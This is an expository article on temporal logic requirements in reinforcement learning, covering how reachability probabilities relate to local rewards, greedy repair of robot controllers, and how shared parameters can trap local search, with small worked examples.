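# Why global temporal logic properties are hard to enforce with locally optimal policy search

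## Requirements on whole runs and rewards for single steps

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time. Amir Pnueli brought it into computer science in 1977 to reason about programs, and engineers now use it to write requirements for robots, network protocols and other controlled systems, such as that a vehicle never leaves its lane or that every request eventually gets a reply. Reinforcement learning is a way to produce a controller for such a system. A learning algorithm tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step, and adjusts the controller to increase the total reward.

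A requirement such as "reach the charger with probability at least 0.95" covers every possible run of the system from start to finish, while a reward is given for a single step. Researchers often infer from this difference, partly wrongly, that temporal requirements do not break down into step-by-step rewards, and that methods which improve a controller by small changes will therefore have trouble with them. An example with a very small robot is enough to introduce the terms needed to explain which part is wrong.

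### A robot, a charger and a pit

The robot moves on a grid of two by two cells and starts at the bottom left. The charger stands in the cell above, the pit is the cell to the right, and a wall fills the remaining corner. At the start the robot has three actions:

- If it drives, it reaches the charger with probability 0.9 and skids sideways into the pit with probability 0.1.
- If it creeps, it reaches the charger with probability 0.38, slides into the pit with probability 0.02, and spins its wheels without moving with probability 0.6.
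- If it waits, it stays where it is.

The charger and the pit both hold the robot for good once it arrives.

This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model with states (here the three open cells), actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The distribution depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state or, more generally, after each history. "Always creep" needs only the current state, while "creep twice, then drive" needs memory because the robot has to count. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines the next state, so the MDP becomes a random process over states, called the *induced Markov chain*. Under "always creep", the robot moves from the start to the charger with probability 0.38, moves to the pit with probability 0.02,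 and stays at the start with probability 0.6. A *run* is an infinite sequence of states in this chain.

A policy with memory induces a larger chain. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines the states of this chain as whole histories, because the policy may choose different actions on two visits to the same cell.

### Statements about one run and statements about a policy

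*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for statements about one whole run. It starts from simple facts that hold or fail in each state, such as "at the charger" or "in the pit", joins them with "not", "and" and "or", and adds operators for time. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, list the usual four:

- *Next* $p$ ($\bigcirc p$): $p$ holds in the next state of the run.
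- *Eventually* $p$ ($\Diamond p$): $p$ holds now or at some later point.
- *Always* $p$ ($\Box p$): $p$ holds now and at every later point.
- $p$ *until* $q$ ($p\,\mathcal{U}\,q$): $q$ holds at some point, and $p$ holds at every step before it.

"Eventually" and "always" can both be defined from "until". "Eventually $p$" is the same as "true until $p$", and "always $p$" is the same as "not eventually not $p$". The operators can also be combined. $\Diamond\Box p$ means that the run at some point reaches $p$ and never leaves it, while $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ keeps recurring forever, as a patrol route requires.

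The robot's task in LTL is $\neg\text{pit}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{charger}$. The run "start, start, charger, charger, …" satisfies it, and the run "start, pit, pit, …" violates it. A run in which the robot waits forever also violates it, though that run satisfies "always not in the pit". Each run either satisfies the formula or violates it. The *satisfaction probability* of a policy is the probability that a run generated by that policy satisfies the formula.

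*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) puts the probability bound in the formula, so the robot's requirement becomes $P_{\ge 0.95}(\neg\text{pit}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{charger})$. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses almost the same example, with a goal, a pit and a bound of 0.5. Makarova and Abbas anticipate the question of why the bound is not 0.51, and answer that engineering thresholds often come from a study of how frequently components fail and a wider argument about acceptable risk.

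The number makes the formula a requirement on policies instead of single runs. Suppose the robot creeps and slides into the pit on its first move. That run violates the LTL formula, but the PCTL formula can still be true because it allows one run in twenty to end in the pit. A thousand successful runs in a row would be good evidence for the PCTL formula but would not make it true. Only the whole Markov chain induced by the policy can satisfy or violate a PCTL bound.

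PCTL also allows a probability bound inside the description of a run, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot always stays in cells from which it is likely to avoid the pit". LTL does not allow this, but it can express some properties that PCTL cannot. Most work on safe reinforcement learning uses neither logic in full. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) observe that existing methods mostly handle limits on expected cost or plain avoidance of bad states, while engineers often state safety in richer logics such as PCTL.

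### Computing the probability of arrival

The simplest quantity of this kind is the *reachability probability*, the probability that a run ever enters a given set of target states. Write $x_s$ for its value from state $s$ under a policy that looks only at the current state. Then

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a target,}\\ 0 & \text{if no run from } s \text{ can reach a target,}\\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

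where $P(s,s')$ is the probability that the induced chain moves from $s$ to $s'$. The last line is an average over successors: the chance of arriving from here is the chance of arriving from wherever the next step leads.

With the charger as target and "always creep" as policy, the chain has three states. The charger has value 1, the pit has value 0, and the start satisfies

$$x = 0.38\cdot 1 + 0.02\cdot 0 + 0.6\,x,$$

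so $0.4x = 0.38$ and $x = 0.95$. Under "always drive" the value is simply 0.9. Creeping therefore meets the bound of 0.95 (just), and driving misses it, even though driving is more than twice as likely to reach the charger on the very next move.

The equations need the zero line to set the value to 0 where the charger can't be reached. Under "always wait", the charger can't be reached from the start, so the correct value there is 0. The averaging equation alone would be $x = x$, which every number solves.

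*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the probability of avoiding a set of states as one minus the probability of reaching it. Always waiting avoids the pit with probability 1, better than any other policy, but never charges the robot. The paper also distinguishes bounded reachability, which allows at most $k$ steps, from unbounded reachability. Creeping gets the robot to the charger within two moves with probability $0.38 + 0.6\cdot 0.38 = 0.608$, far below the 0.95 with unlimited time.

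A policy can also mix its actions. Let the robot drive with probability $q$ and creep with probability $1-q$, with a fresh draw at every step. The same equation now gives

$$x(q) = \frac{0.38 + 0.52\,q}{0.4 + 0.6\,q}.$$

A chain like this, with an adjustable parameter in its transition probabilities, is a *parametric Markov chain*. The value falls nonlinearly from 0.95 at $q=0$ to 0.9 at $q=1$. At $q=0.5$ it is about 0.914, less than the midpoint of 0.925. The value would equal the midpoint if the robot tossed a coin once and kept to the outcome, but the robot tosses again after every wheel-spin, and each new toss is another chance to drive. The parameter enters the calculation once for every visit to the cell, so reachability probabilities are in general ratios of polynomials in the parameters.

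### Rewards, gradients and local search

A *local reward* is a number that the designer fixes in advance for each state or transition, regardless of the rest of the run and the rest of the policy. Makarova and Abbas give a typical choice for a robot that has to get somewhere: something positive at the destination, −100 at obstacles, 0 everywhere else. Adding up the rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ along a run gives the *total reward*. The more common quantity is the *discounted reward*,

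$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots,$$

in which a *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1 multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Discounting keeps the sum finite on endless runs as long as the rewards themselves stay bounded. Whichever sum the designer picks, the goal of reinforcement learning is a policy whose expected sum is as high as possible.

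*Policy gradient* methods look for such a policy by adjusting its parameters $\theta$, "ascending the gradient of the expected return" (*Reasoning without Regret*, 2025). Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $\tau$ a run and $R(\tau)$ its reward sum. The objective $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$ is difficult to optimize because $\theta$ affects which runs occur.

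*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) goes through the standard way around this. The probability of a run is a product, with one factor for each action the policy picks and one for each move the environment makes:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\rho(s_0)$ is the probability of the starting state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum contain $\theta$. Since the gradient of $p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm, the result is

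$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The environment's probabilities no longer appear, so a learner that doesn't know them can still estimate the gradient. It runs the current policy many times, multiplies each run's reward by the sum on the right, and averages the results.

The robot's parameter is $q$. A run earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the charger and 0 if it doesn't. At $q = 0.5$, a run in which the robot drives straight to the charger contributes $+2$ to the average, and a run in which it creeps, spins its wheels, creeps again and arrives contributes $-4$. Runs that end in the pit contribute nothing. The average over all runs is about $-0.04$, which agrees with the slope of $x(q)$, $-0.02/(0.4+0.6q)^2$. This average is small compared with the contributions of single runs, but its sign is right. The slope is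 negative for every $q$, so a learner that follows it will drive less and less until it always creeps.

The formula credits every action in a run with the same number. *A First-Principles Derivation* calls this causally coarse, because an action cannot influence rewards that came before it. The usual refinement credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. This changes nothing for the robot, because its only reward comes at the end of the run. The first futile creep still gets as much credit as the move that reached the charger.

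Policy gradient is a kind of *local search*, which moves from the current policy to a better nearby one until it finds none. "Nearby" can mean a small change in the parameters or a different action in a single state. The search stops at a *local optimum*, a policy that no nearby policy beats, although a distant one may. When the policy must also meet a requirement, the definition has to include it. Makarova and Abbas call a policy locally optimal if no switch of action in a single state raises the expected reward without breaking the PCTL constraint. The robot with its one parameter $q$ can't get stuck at a poor local optimum, because its curve only falls and so its only local optimum is the global one.

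### The usual claim, and a correction

Much of the literature contrasts local rewards with global requirements. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023) explain that reinforcement learning assumes rewards that depend only on the current state and action, but that "most control objectives are global properties of system trajectories". In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) contrast "a local reward with each transition" with "the desired properties of the global behavior", which they find more natural to state in logic. In a later tutorial, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2023) attribute several problems with long tasks to the need to encode them in rewards, including that the task is hard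 to express and that the learner may collect reward in unintended ways. Littman and colleagues make the strongest claim, that LTL can express tasks that "cannot be expressed using simple reward functions".

Most of these passages make a modest claim. Balakrishnan and colleagues call designing local rewards for a global objective "tedious, manual and error-prone", but they don't call it impossible. In their best example, which concerns memory, a robot must visit region $R_1$ and then region $R_2$. The reward for its next step has to depend on whether it has already been to $R_1$, which its position alone doesn't determine.

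The strong version, that a global probability can never be a sum of local rewards, is false. Pay a reward of 1 when a run first enters the target set $T$, and 0 at every other step. Don't discount. A run that enters $T$ collects exactly 1 in total, and a run that never does collects 0. The expected total is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = 1\cdot\Pr(\Diamond T) + 0\cdot\big(1-\Pr(\Diamond T)\big) = \Pr(\Diamond T).$$

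The expected reward equals the reachability probability for every policy, not just the best one. We can check this with the creeping robot, which earns its reward of 1 on the first move with probability 0.38, on the second with probability $0.6\cdot 0.38$, on the third with probability $0.6^2\cdot 0.38$, and so on. Its expected reward is the sum of this series, $0.38/0.4 = 0.95$.

A local reward isn't supposed to depend on the past. The word "first" doesn't break this rule here, because the robot never leaves the charger, so the step from the start to the charger can happen only once. In other models, the same effect takes one extra state. Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, put a reward of 1 on the target and 0 on every other state, and send the process from the target into a sink where nothing more happens. They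 mention the identity only in passing. Cutting the run short at the target is harmless because what the system does afterward doesn't affect whether it reached the target.

Balakrishnan and colleagues, who draw the contrast between local and global, also prove a version of the same identity. Each of their tasks has a time limit and is specified by a finite automaton that reads the run. They add the automaton's state to the robot's own, an idea close to the reward machines in a later case. On this enlarged state space, they give a constant reward the first time the automaton accepts, so the expected total reward equals that constant times the probability of satisfying the task. A policy with more expected reward is therefore always more likely to complete the task.

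The identity holds only for the undiscounted sum, because a discount factor shrinks the reward for late arrivals. It also gives a probability without setting a threshold for success. The reward is 0.95 for always creeping and 0.9 for always driving, but these values alone don't determine whether one is acceptable and the other a failure.

Maximizing one probability at a time can fail when PCTL formulas are nested, as Ohlmann and colleagues show with a small MDP. At the start, one action gives a 3/4 probability of never reaching a bad state, and another gives 2/3. The formula requires that, with probability at least 7/12, the run always stays in states from which the chance of avoiding the bad state is itself at least 7/12. After the first action, half of all runs pass through a state where that chance is only 1/2, so at most half can meet the condition and the formula fails. After the second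 action, a third of the runs enter a state from which the bad state is certain, but the other two thirds meet the condition, and 2/3 is more than 7/12. The formula therefore holds only under the policy that is more likely to reach the bad state. Whether a state counts as safe here depends on the policy, so a designer can't mark the safe states in advance and reward staying in them.

### Three readings of "does not decompose"

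People who write that a temporal requirement doesn't decompose into local rewards can mean quite different things by it:

1. No sum of step rewards equals the property. For a single reachability probability without discounting, the identity above has already refuted this. It remains a live claim where the task needs memory that the states don't hold, or where the sum has to be a discounted one.
2. No step can be judged without knowing the rest of the policy. One creeping move from the start is worth 0.38 plus 0.6 times the value of whatever the robot does after a wheel-spin. If it drives from then on, the move is worth $0.38 + 0.6\cdot 0.9 = 0.92$, and if it keeps creeping, 0.95. The reward for the move never changed. Its contribution to the requirement did.
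3. No reward fixed in advance makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Lower the robot's bound from 0.95 to 0.92, and every mixture of driving and creeping up to $q = 0.375$ becomes acceptable. The reward for arrival still ranks $q=0$ above all the others. On this reading, no other choice of local rewards would draw the line at 0.375 either.

These claims are independent enough that evidence for one may not support another. The identity between reward and reachability refutes the first claim in the simplest setting but doesn't bear on the other two. Makarova and Abbas cite results that no fixed reward on single states can capture LTL requirements in general. They note that nobody has shown whether those results carry over to PCTL, "though we suspect they do".

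Local conditions other than rewards can enforce a global requirement. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that a broad class of PCTL safety requirements follows from inequalities that a policy has to meet at each transition, in an MDP with suitably enlarged states. For part of that class, their algorithm finds such a policy by computing lower bounds on satisfaction probabilities and tightening them round by round. But the numbers in those inequalities are estimates of what happens later in the run, and a designer who writes a reward table before any policy exists has no such estimates.

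The seven worked cases test each of the three readings, beginning with a robot whose controller changes in one state at a time.

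## Repairing a robot's controller one state at a time

A robot trained by reinforcement learning to cross a square grid ends about 16% of its runs in a fatal cell, but the requirement allows only 0.1%. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015) bring such a controller within its limit by changing its behaviour in one cell at a time. If the designer can set the behaviour in each cell independently, the method doesn't get stuck, although local changes would usually be expected to when the requirement concerns whole runs.

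### The repair loop

The method starts from the Markov chain that the learned controller induces. Each state has a row of probabilities, one for each possible next state. Some rows contain adjustable parameters, each of which must stay within a set interval. One state $t$ represents failure, and the probability of reaching $t$ from the starting state must be at most $\lambda$.

Finding parameter values that meet such a bound is called *model repair*. Bartocci and colleagues, who introduced the problem in 2011, wrote the failure probability as a single formula in all the parameters and handed it to a nonlinear optimizer. The formula soon becomes enormous, and Pathak and colleagues report that this approach fails even on very small systems. *Model Repair Revamped*, a later paper on the same problem, *Model Repair Revamped* (2021), lists several ways around the difficulty, among them a series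 of easier convex problems, and describes the 2015 method as "a greedy approach exploiting monotonicity". The greedy method never writes the formula down. It repeats four steps:

1. A *model checker*, a program that calculates such probabilities from the model, computes the failure probability $p_s$ from every state $s$ under the current controller.
2. If the value at the starting state is at most $\lambda$, the loop stops.
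3. Otherwise the program looks for a state $s$ whose row it can change from $P(s,\cdot)$ to $\hat P(s,\cdot)$, within the parameter intervals, so that
$$\sum_{s'} \hat P(s,s')\,p_{s'} < \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,p_{s'}.$$
If there is no such state, the loop stops.
4. The program makes the change and returns to step 1.

The inequality requires the next state to be less dangerous on average, as measured by the probabilities just computed. Pathak and colleagues call a change that achieves this a *local repair*. They also forbid repairs that remove a transition entirely or create a new one.

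The order of the repairs affects the running time. The program takes the most probable path from the start to failure and looks for a repairable state on it, preferably near the end, then tries the next most probable path. If it repaired a state near the start first, later repairs further along the path would change how dangerous that state's successors are, and it might have to repair the state again. For the chosen state, it prefers the repair that keeps the parameters closest to their original values. But it chooses the state without considering how far the parameters must move, so the final controller may differ from the learned one more than is necessary to meet the bound.

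### Catching a ball in two places

Pathak and colleagues illustrate the loop with a ball and a robot, each in place 1 or place 2. At every step the ball goes to either place with probability 1/2. The robot stays in place 1 with probability $\tfrac12+x$ and stays in place 2 with probability $\tfrac12+y$, where $x$ and $y$ can vary between −0.4 and 0.4. The run ends when the robot and the ball are in the same place. Catching the ball in place 2 is dangerous, so it counts as a failure.

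Write $p_{12}$ for the failure probability when the ball is in place 1 and the robot in place 2, and $p_{21}$ for the reverse. A catch in place 1 has failure probability 0, and a catch in place 2 has failure probability 1. The averaging equation for reachability gives

$$\begin{aligned}
p_{12} &= \left(\tfrac14+\tfrac y2\right)(p_{12}+1) + \left(\tfrac14-\tfrac y2\right)(0+p_{21}),\\
p_{21} &= \left(\tfrac14-\tfrac x2\right)(p_{12}+1) + \left(\tfrac14+\tfrac x2\right)(0+p_{21}).
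\end{aligned}$$

Each parameter appears in one row only. With $x=y=0$ both probabilities are 1/2.

The repair in the paper raises $x$ to 0.2, so a robot in place 1 stays there more often. In the row for $p_{21}$, the two next states with the robot in place 1 now have probability 0.35 each, and the two with the robot in place 2 have 0.15 each. By the old failure probabilities, the average danger of the next state is

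$$0.35\cdot 0 + 0.35\cdot 0.5 + 0.15\cdot 0.5 + 0.15\cdot 1 = 0.4,$$

which is below 0.5, so the change is a repair. Solving the equations again gives $p_{21}=1/3$ and $p_{12}=4/9$. The first value fell below the predicted 0.4 because the run can come back to the same state and benefit from the repair again. The second fell although its row is the same as before, because some runs that start there pass through the repaired state.

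The paper's example ends here, but we can continue it by hand. When the robot is in place 2 and the ball is in place 1, staying leads to next states with an average danger of $(0.444+1)/2=0.722$, while leaving leads to an average of $(0+0.333)/2=0.167$. The best repair therefore lowers $y$ to its limit of −0.4. A third repair raises $x$ to its limit.

| $x$ | $y$ | $p_{12}$ | $p_{21}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
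| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.444 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.182 | 0.273 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

When the run starts with the robot in place 2, the loop stops at the third line if the bound is 0.2. If the bound is 0.05, the loop continues to the fourth line and stops there because no repair is left. This model is small enough that the full formula, $p_{12} = (1-x+y)/(2-x-y)$, is manageable. Its lowest value on the permitted intervals is 0.1, so no other choice of $x$ and $y$ would meet the 0.05 bound either.

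### Why a repair never makes any state worse

A repair changes the old probabilities used to judge it, so it isn't obvious that it must help under the new controller. The proof uses the old values $p_s$ as fixed danger scores along a run of the new controller.

1. At each step, the average score of the next state is at most the score of the current state. In a state whose row hasn't changed the two are equal, by the averaging equation. In a repaired state the average is lower, by the definition of a repair.
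2. Since no step can raise the average score, the average after $n$ steps is at most the score of the state where the run began, whichever state that was.
3. A run that has failed within $n$ steps is still in $t$, which has score 1. Every other run has a score of at least 0. The probability of having failed within $n$ steps is therefore no more than the average score after $n$ steps.

Together these steps give, for a run of the new controller from any state $s$,

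$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_s[p_{s_n}] \;\le\; p_s.$$

This is true for every $n$, so the probability of ever failing, $\hat p_s$, is also at most $p_s$. It is strictly lower in the repaired state because $\hat p_s = \sum \hat P(s,s')\,\hat p_{s'} \le \sum \hat P(s,s')\,p_{s'} < p_s$.

Pathak and colleagues prove this with powers of the transition matrix, but the principle is more general than their algorithm. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the Knaster–Tarski theorem on monotone functions and uses it to check the output of model checkers. Given a claimed upper bound on the failure probability from each state, a simple program can test the inequality of step 1 in every state. If all the tests pass, the bounds are correct. The old failure probabilities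 are such a certificate for the repaired controller.

The proof also covers changes to several rows at once, provided each lowers the average by the same set of scores.

### Why nothing better exists when no repair is left

Although a method that only ever improves can stop at a poor local optimum, this one doesn't. To see why, suppose that the designer can set each row independently and that the loop has no repairs left to make. Then, in every state, every permitted row gives an average score of at least $p_s$ for the next state.

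Under any rival controller, however many rows it changes, the average score can never fall from one step to the next, so after $n$ steps it is at least $p_s$. A finite chain can't keep running a risk of failure forever without failing, so in the long run the rival either fails, where the score is 1, or enters a part of the model from which failure is impossible, where the score is 0. The average score therefore approaches the rival's own failure probability, which must be at least $p_s$, so the rival is no safer from any state.

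The argument needs independence because it considers the rival one row at a time, and each row must be available as a repair by itself. Pathak and colleagues state their completeness theorem without this condition. The next case, where several states share a parameter, tests whether the theorem holds without it.

The loop might also run forever in smaller and smaller steps. The paper's remedy is to make each repair shift either a fixed minimum amount of probability or as much as the intervals allow.

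The argument also depends on the ban on adding or removing transitions, because it gives score 0 to states where the rival controller is safe forever. The robot with the charger and the pit shows what can happen without the ban. If it always creeps, it ends in the pit with probability 0.05. If it waits one step and then creeps, the probability is still 0.05, so a test of single steps finds no advantage in waiting. Yet a robot that always waits never falls in. *On reachability of Markov decision processes* (Li, Guo and Guo, 2023) gives a more extreme example, in which a policy that goes straight to failure from every state passes the one-step test, although standing still would be safe. The paper's algorithm first finds all the states in which some policy can stay safe forever, has the controller do so there, and improves only the remaining states. Under the ban, a controller with no repair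 left is the safest among those with the same possible moves, and a repair cannot make the robot safe by parking it.

Dynamic programming has long used this argument to justify *policy improvement*. Each round computes the current policy's value in every state, then switches to the action with the best average value after one step wherever that helps. Li and colleagues prove that, once their algorithm has dealt with the safe states, no round raises the failure probability from any state, and each round that changes the policy lowers it from at least one. Because only finitely many policies pick one action per state, the rounds eventually end, and the final policy has the minimum failure probability.

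*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) lists policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy, alongside linear programming and value iteration as a standard way to compute the best possible reachability probability. One could therefore compute the safest controller directly. Pathak and colleagues instead repair the controller that the robot has learned, because they want to stay close to it and stop as soon as the repaired version is safe enough.

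### Results on the grid

The main experiment used square grids with 48 to 1,024 cells a side. The controllers came from reinforcement learning, the bound on failure was 0.001, and each run had a 45-minute limit. In most runs the program called the model checker after every repair, but in two it made a batch of repairs between calls.

| Cells per side | States | Failure before | Failure after | Rounds | Model checking (s) | Choosing states (s) |
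|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2,305 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 77 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 4,097 | 0.182 | 0.001 | 53 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| 96 | 9,217 | 0.189 | 0.001 | 82 | 7.17 | 6.00 |
| 128 | 16,385 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 80 | 15.29 | 8.46 |
| 256 | 65,537 | 0.130 | 0.000 | 111 | 129.32 | 63.6 |
| 512 | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0.101 | 60 | timeout | timeout |
| 512, batches of 20 | 262,145 | 0.168 | 0 | 11 | 144.79 | 21.73 |
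| 1,024 | 1,048,577 | 0.105 | 0.104 | 3 | timeout | timeout |
| 1,024, batches of 100 | 1,048,577 | 0.105 | 0.036 | 3 | 377.99 | 28.91 |

On grids up to 256 cells a side, the repair loop worked as expected from the theory, with surprisingly few changes. 77 repairs were enough for the 2,305 states of the smallest grid, and 111 for the more than 65,000 states of the 256-by-256 grid. The learned controllers were apparently bad in only a few places, and the model checker's output was enough to find them.

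Computing the new rows took at most 0.003 seconds in any completed run. Pathak and colleagues say that model checking took most of the time. This is true from 96 cells upward, but on the two smallest grids choosing the next state took slightly longer. One round of model checking took about a hundredth of a second on the 48 grid and more than a second on the 256 grid. On the 512 grid, the program ran out of time with the failure probability still at 0.101, and on the 1,024 grid it made only three repairs.

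With batches, the repair succeeded on the 512 grid in only eleven rounds, but the result went well past the bound and changed 1,760 transitions. The batched run at 1,024 was less successful than Pathak and colleagues suggest. It terminated within the time limit, as they report, but with a failure probability of 0.036, which is 36 times the bound. They don't explain why it stopped there.

The reported results also don't include how long the repaired robots take to reach their goal. The repair removes no transitions, so a robot that was certain to end up either at the goal or in a fatal cell still will, and fewer failures mean more arrivals. But the robots could arrive much later, and the repair condition does nothing to discourage that.

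Later work kept the same scheme. *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella, 2015) applied it to robots that work near people. *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning* (2017), by the same three authors, reports that the scheme did better than comparable repair methods on an artificially generated test problem. The 2015 experiments relied on the model checkers PRISM and MRMC, which were both very slow on the largest grid. A similar loop would be easier to program today with Storm, a newer model checker. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) recommends Storm's Python tools for building simple algorithms quickly.

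### A local signal that changes with the controller

The repair loop works because it scores each step correctly, by the change in failure probability $p_{s'}-p_s$ from one state to the next. Under the current controller, this change averages zero in every state. A new row for a state is a repair exactly when it makes that state's average negative. The program can therefore judge a proposed change to one state without simulating any runs.

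But this score is not a local reward, because it depends on the rest of the controller and can't be fixed in advance. In the ball-catching example, the step in which the ball goes from place 2 to place 1 while the robot goes the other way has a score of $p_{12}-p_{21}$. That score is 0 under the original controller, +0.111 after the first repair, −0.091 after the second, and 0 again after the third. The step therefore makes failure more likely after the first repair and less likely after the second. It connects the same two states throughout, so its score changes only because of what the robot would do afterwards. A fixed penalty of 1 for failure remains correct under all four controllers, as the identity between reward and reachability requires, but it always assigns 0 to this step.

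So the program has to recompute the scores whenever the controller changes, and recomputing them takes up most of the running time on the larger grids. Repairing states in batches saves time by using the same scores for several repairs. The proof guarantees that a batch leaves no state worse than it was at the last model check, but not that each repair in the batch improves on the one before it.

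A score that doesn't depend on the controller avoids the recomputation. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) compute, once before learning, an upper bound close to the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from each state. The learner tracks a "safety level", the failure probability it is still allowed. At each step it assigns a level to every possible next state. The average of these levels can't exceed the current level, and no state may receive a level below its precomputed bound. An unsafe state has a bound of 1, so the argument about average scores applies again, and the failure probability stays within the initial level during and after training.

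Both methods assume the relevant transition probabilities are known. A learner that doesn't know them has to estimate the score from sample runs, which can fail badly, as a later case shows.

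## A controller that cannot tell its states apart

The repair loop finds the safest controller when the designer can set the behaviour in each state independently, but many controllers don't allow this. A robot whose sensors give the same reading in two rooms has to behave the same way in both, even if the best action differs between them. Its controller then has one number, called a *shared parameter*, that sets the behaviour in several states. With shared parameters, local search can stop at a poor policy even if the reward matches the reachability probability exactly and the learner knows the whole model.

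### Left twice or right twice

A task of two steps is enough to produce the problem. A controller chooses left or right, and then chooses again. Left both times succeeds with certainty, right both times succeeds with probability 0.8, and one of each always fails. The controller has no memory, and its sensors show the same thing at both steps. The designer can therefore set only one number, the probability $x$ of going left, and the controller makes a fresh draw with that probability at each step. Its success probability is

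$$f(x) = x^2 + 0.8\,(1-x)^2.$$

The curve falls from 0.8 at $x=0$ to its minimum at $x = 4/9 \approx 0.444$, then rises to 1 at $x=1$. Its slope is $3.6x-1.6$. Suppose $x$ must stay between 0.1 and 0.9 so that no transition disappears. Gradient ascent from $x=0.4$, where the slope is −0.16, moves down to $x=0.1$ and stops there with a success probability of 0.658. From $x=0.5$, it moves up to $x=0.9$ and reaches 0.818. Only the second result meets a requirement of 0.8. If the starting points are spread evenly over the allowed interval, 43% of them lead to the worse end.

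At $x=0.1$, the controller usually goes right twice. Raising $x$ slightly mostly adds runs with one left and one right, which all fail. Going left helps only when the controller does it twice, which happens with probability $x^2$.

A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise has expected total $f(x)$ for every $x$, as the identity between reward and reachability requires, so the reward does not cause the trap. The robot that mixed driving and creeping also had a single parameter, which it reused after every wheel-spin, but it had no trap because it used the parameter in only one state. In the two-step task, $x$ sets the behaviour at the start, after a first left and after a first right, and the last two states require opposite actions.

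### What one bit of memory changes

Now let the second choice depend on the first. The controller goes left after a left with probability $y$, and right after a right with probability $z$, so it succeeds with probability

$$xy + 0.8\,(1-x)\,z.$$

At $x=0.1$, $y=0.1$, $z=0.9$, the controller behaves exactly as it did in the trap, with the same success probability of 0.658, but this time the search can leave. The slope in $y$ is $x$, which is at least 0.1, so $y$ rises. The slope in $x$ is $y-0.8z = y-0.72$, which is negative at first and becomes positive once $y$ passes 0.72. Then $x$ rises too, and the search ends with all three parameters at 0.9 and a success probability of 0.882. This is the highest probability that the permitted values allow, and gradient ascent reaches it from every other starting point as well.

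A step counter wouldn't have been enough, because the controller has to remember what it did. Suppose it goes left with probability $x$ at the first step and, regardless of its first move, with probability $y$ at the second. Its success probability is then $xy+0.8(1-x)(1-y)$. At $x=y=0.1$ both slopes are −0.62, so the search still moves away from the optimum at $x=y=1$.

For longer tasks, it's much harder to say how much memory is enough. Heck and colleagues point out that finding a controller under partial information is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. In their method, the designer fixes the memory in advance, and the search is only for the probabilities.

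### Testing the completeness theorem

Pathak and colleagues claim that their repair loop always ends with an optimal solution, given reasonable rules for choosing among repairs. The group's announcement, RWTH Aachen's *Paper accepted at NFM 2015*, explains completeness to mean that "an optimum is always reached". Pathak and colleagues define the loop for all parametric chains, including those in which a parameter appears in several rows. They mention that sharing a parameter makes repairs harder to find, because the program can no longer repair one row by itself.

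A local repair may change several rows, but each changed row must be an improvement according to the old failure probabilities. In the two-step task, any change in $x$ changes three rows. After a first left, the controller fails with probability $1-x$, so that row improves only if $x$ rises. After a first right, it fails with probability $0.2+0.8x$, so that row improves only if $x$ falls. No change in $x$ improves both rows, so there is no local repair at $x=0.1$ or any other value, and the loop stops wherever it starts.

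The table compares $x=0.1$ with a jump to $x=0.9$.

| State | Failure probability at $x=0.1$ | Danger of next state after the jump, by the old values | Failure probability at $x=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.342 | 0.838 | 0.182 |
| After left | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After right | 0.280 | 0.920 | 0.920 |

The jump looks very bad from the start under the old values, which assign 0.9 to the state after a left. That value was correct for a controller that nearly always goes right next. After the jump, the controller no longer does that, and the failure probability from the start drops to 0.182. With a limit of 0.2 on failure, the loop would return a controller that fails with probability 0.342 and report that no repair is left, although $x=0.9$ meets the limit. Better rules for choosing among repairs wouldn't help, because the loop finds no repairs to choose from.

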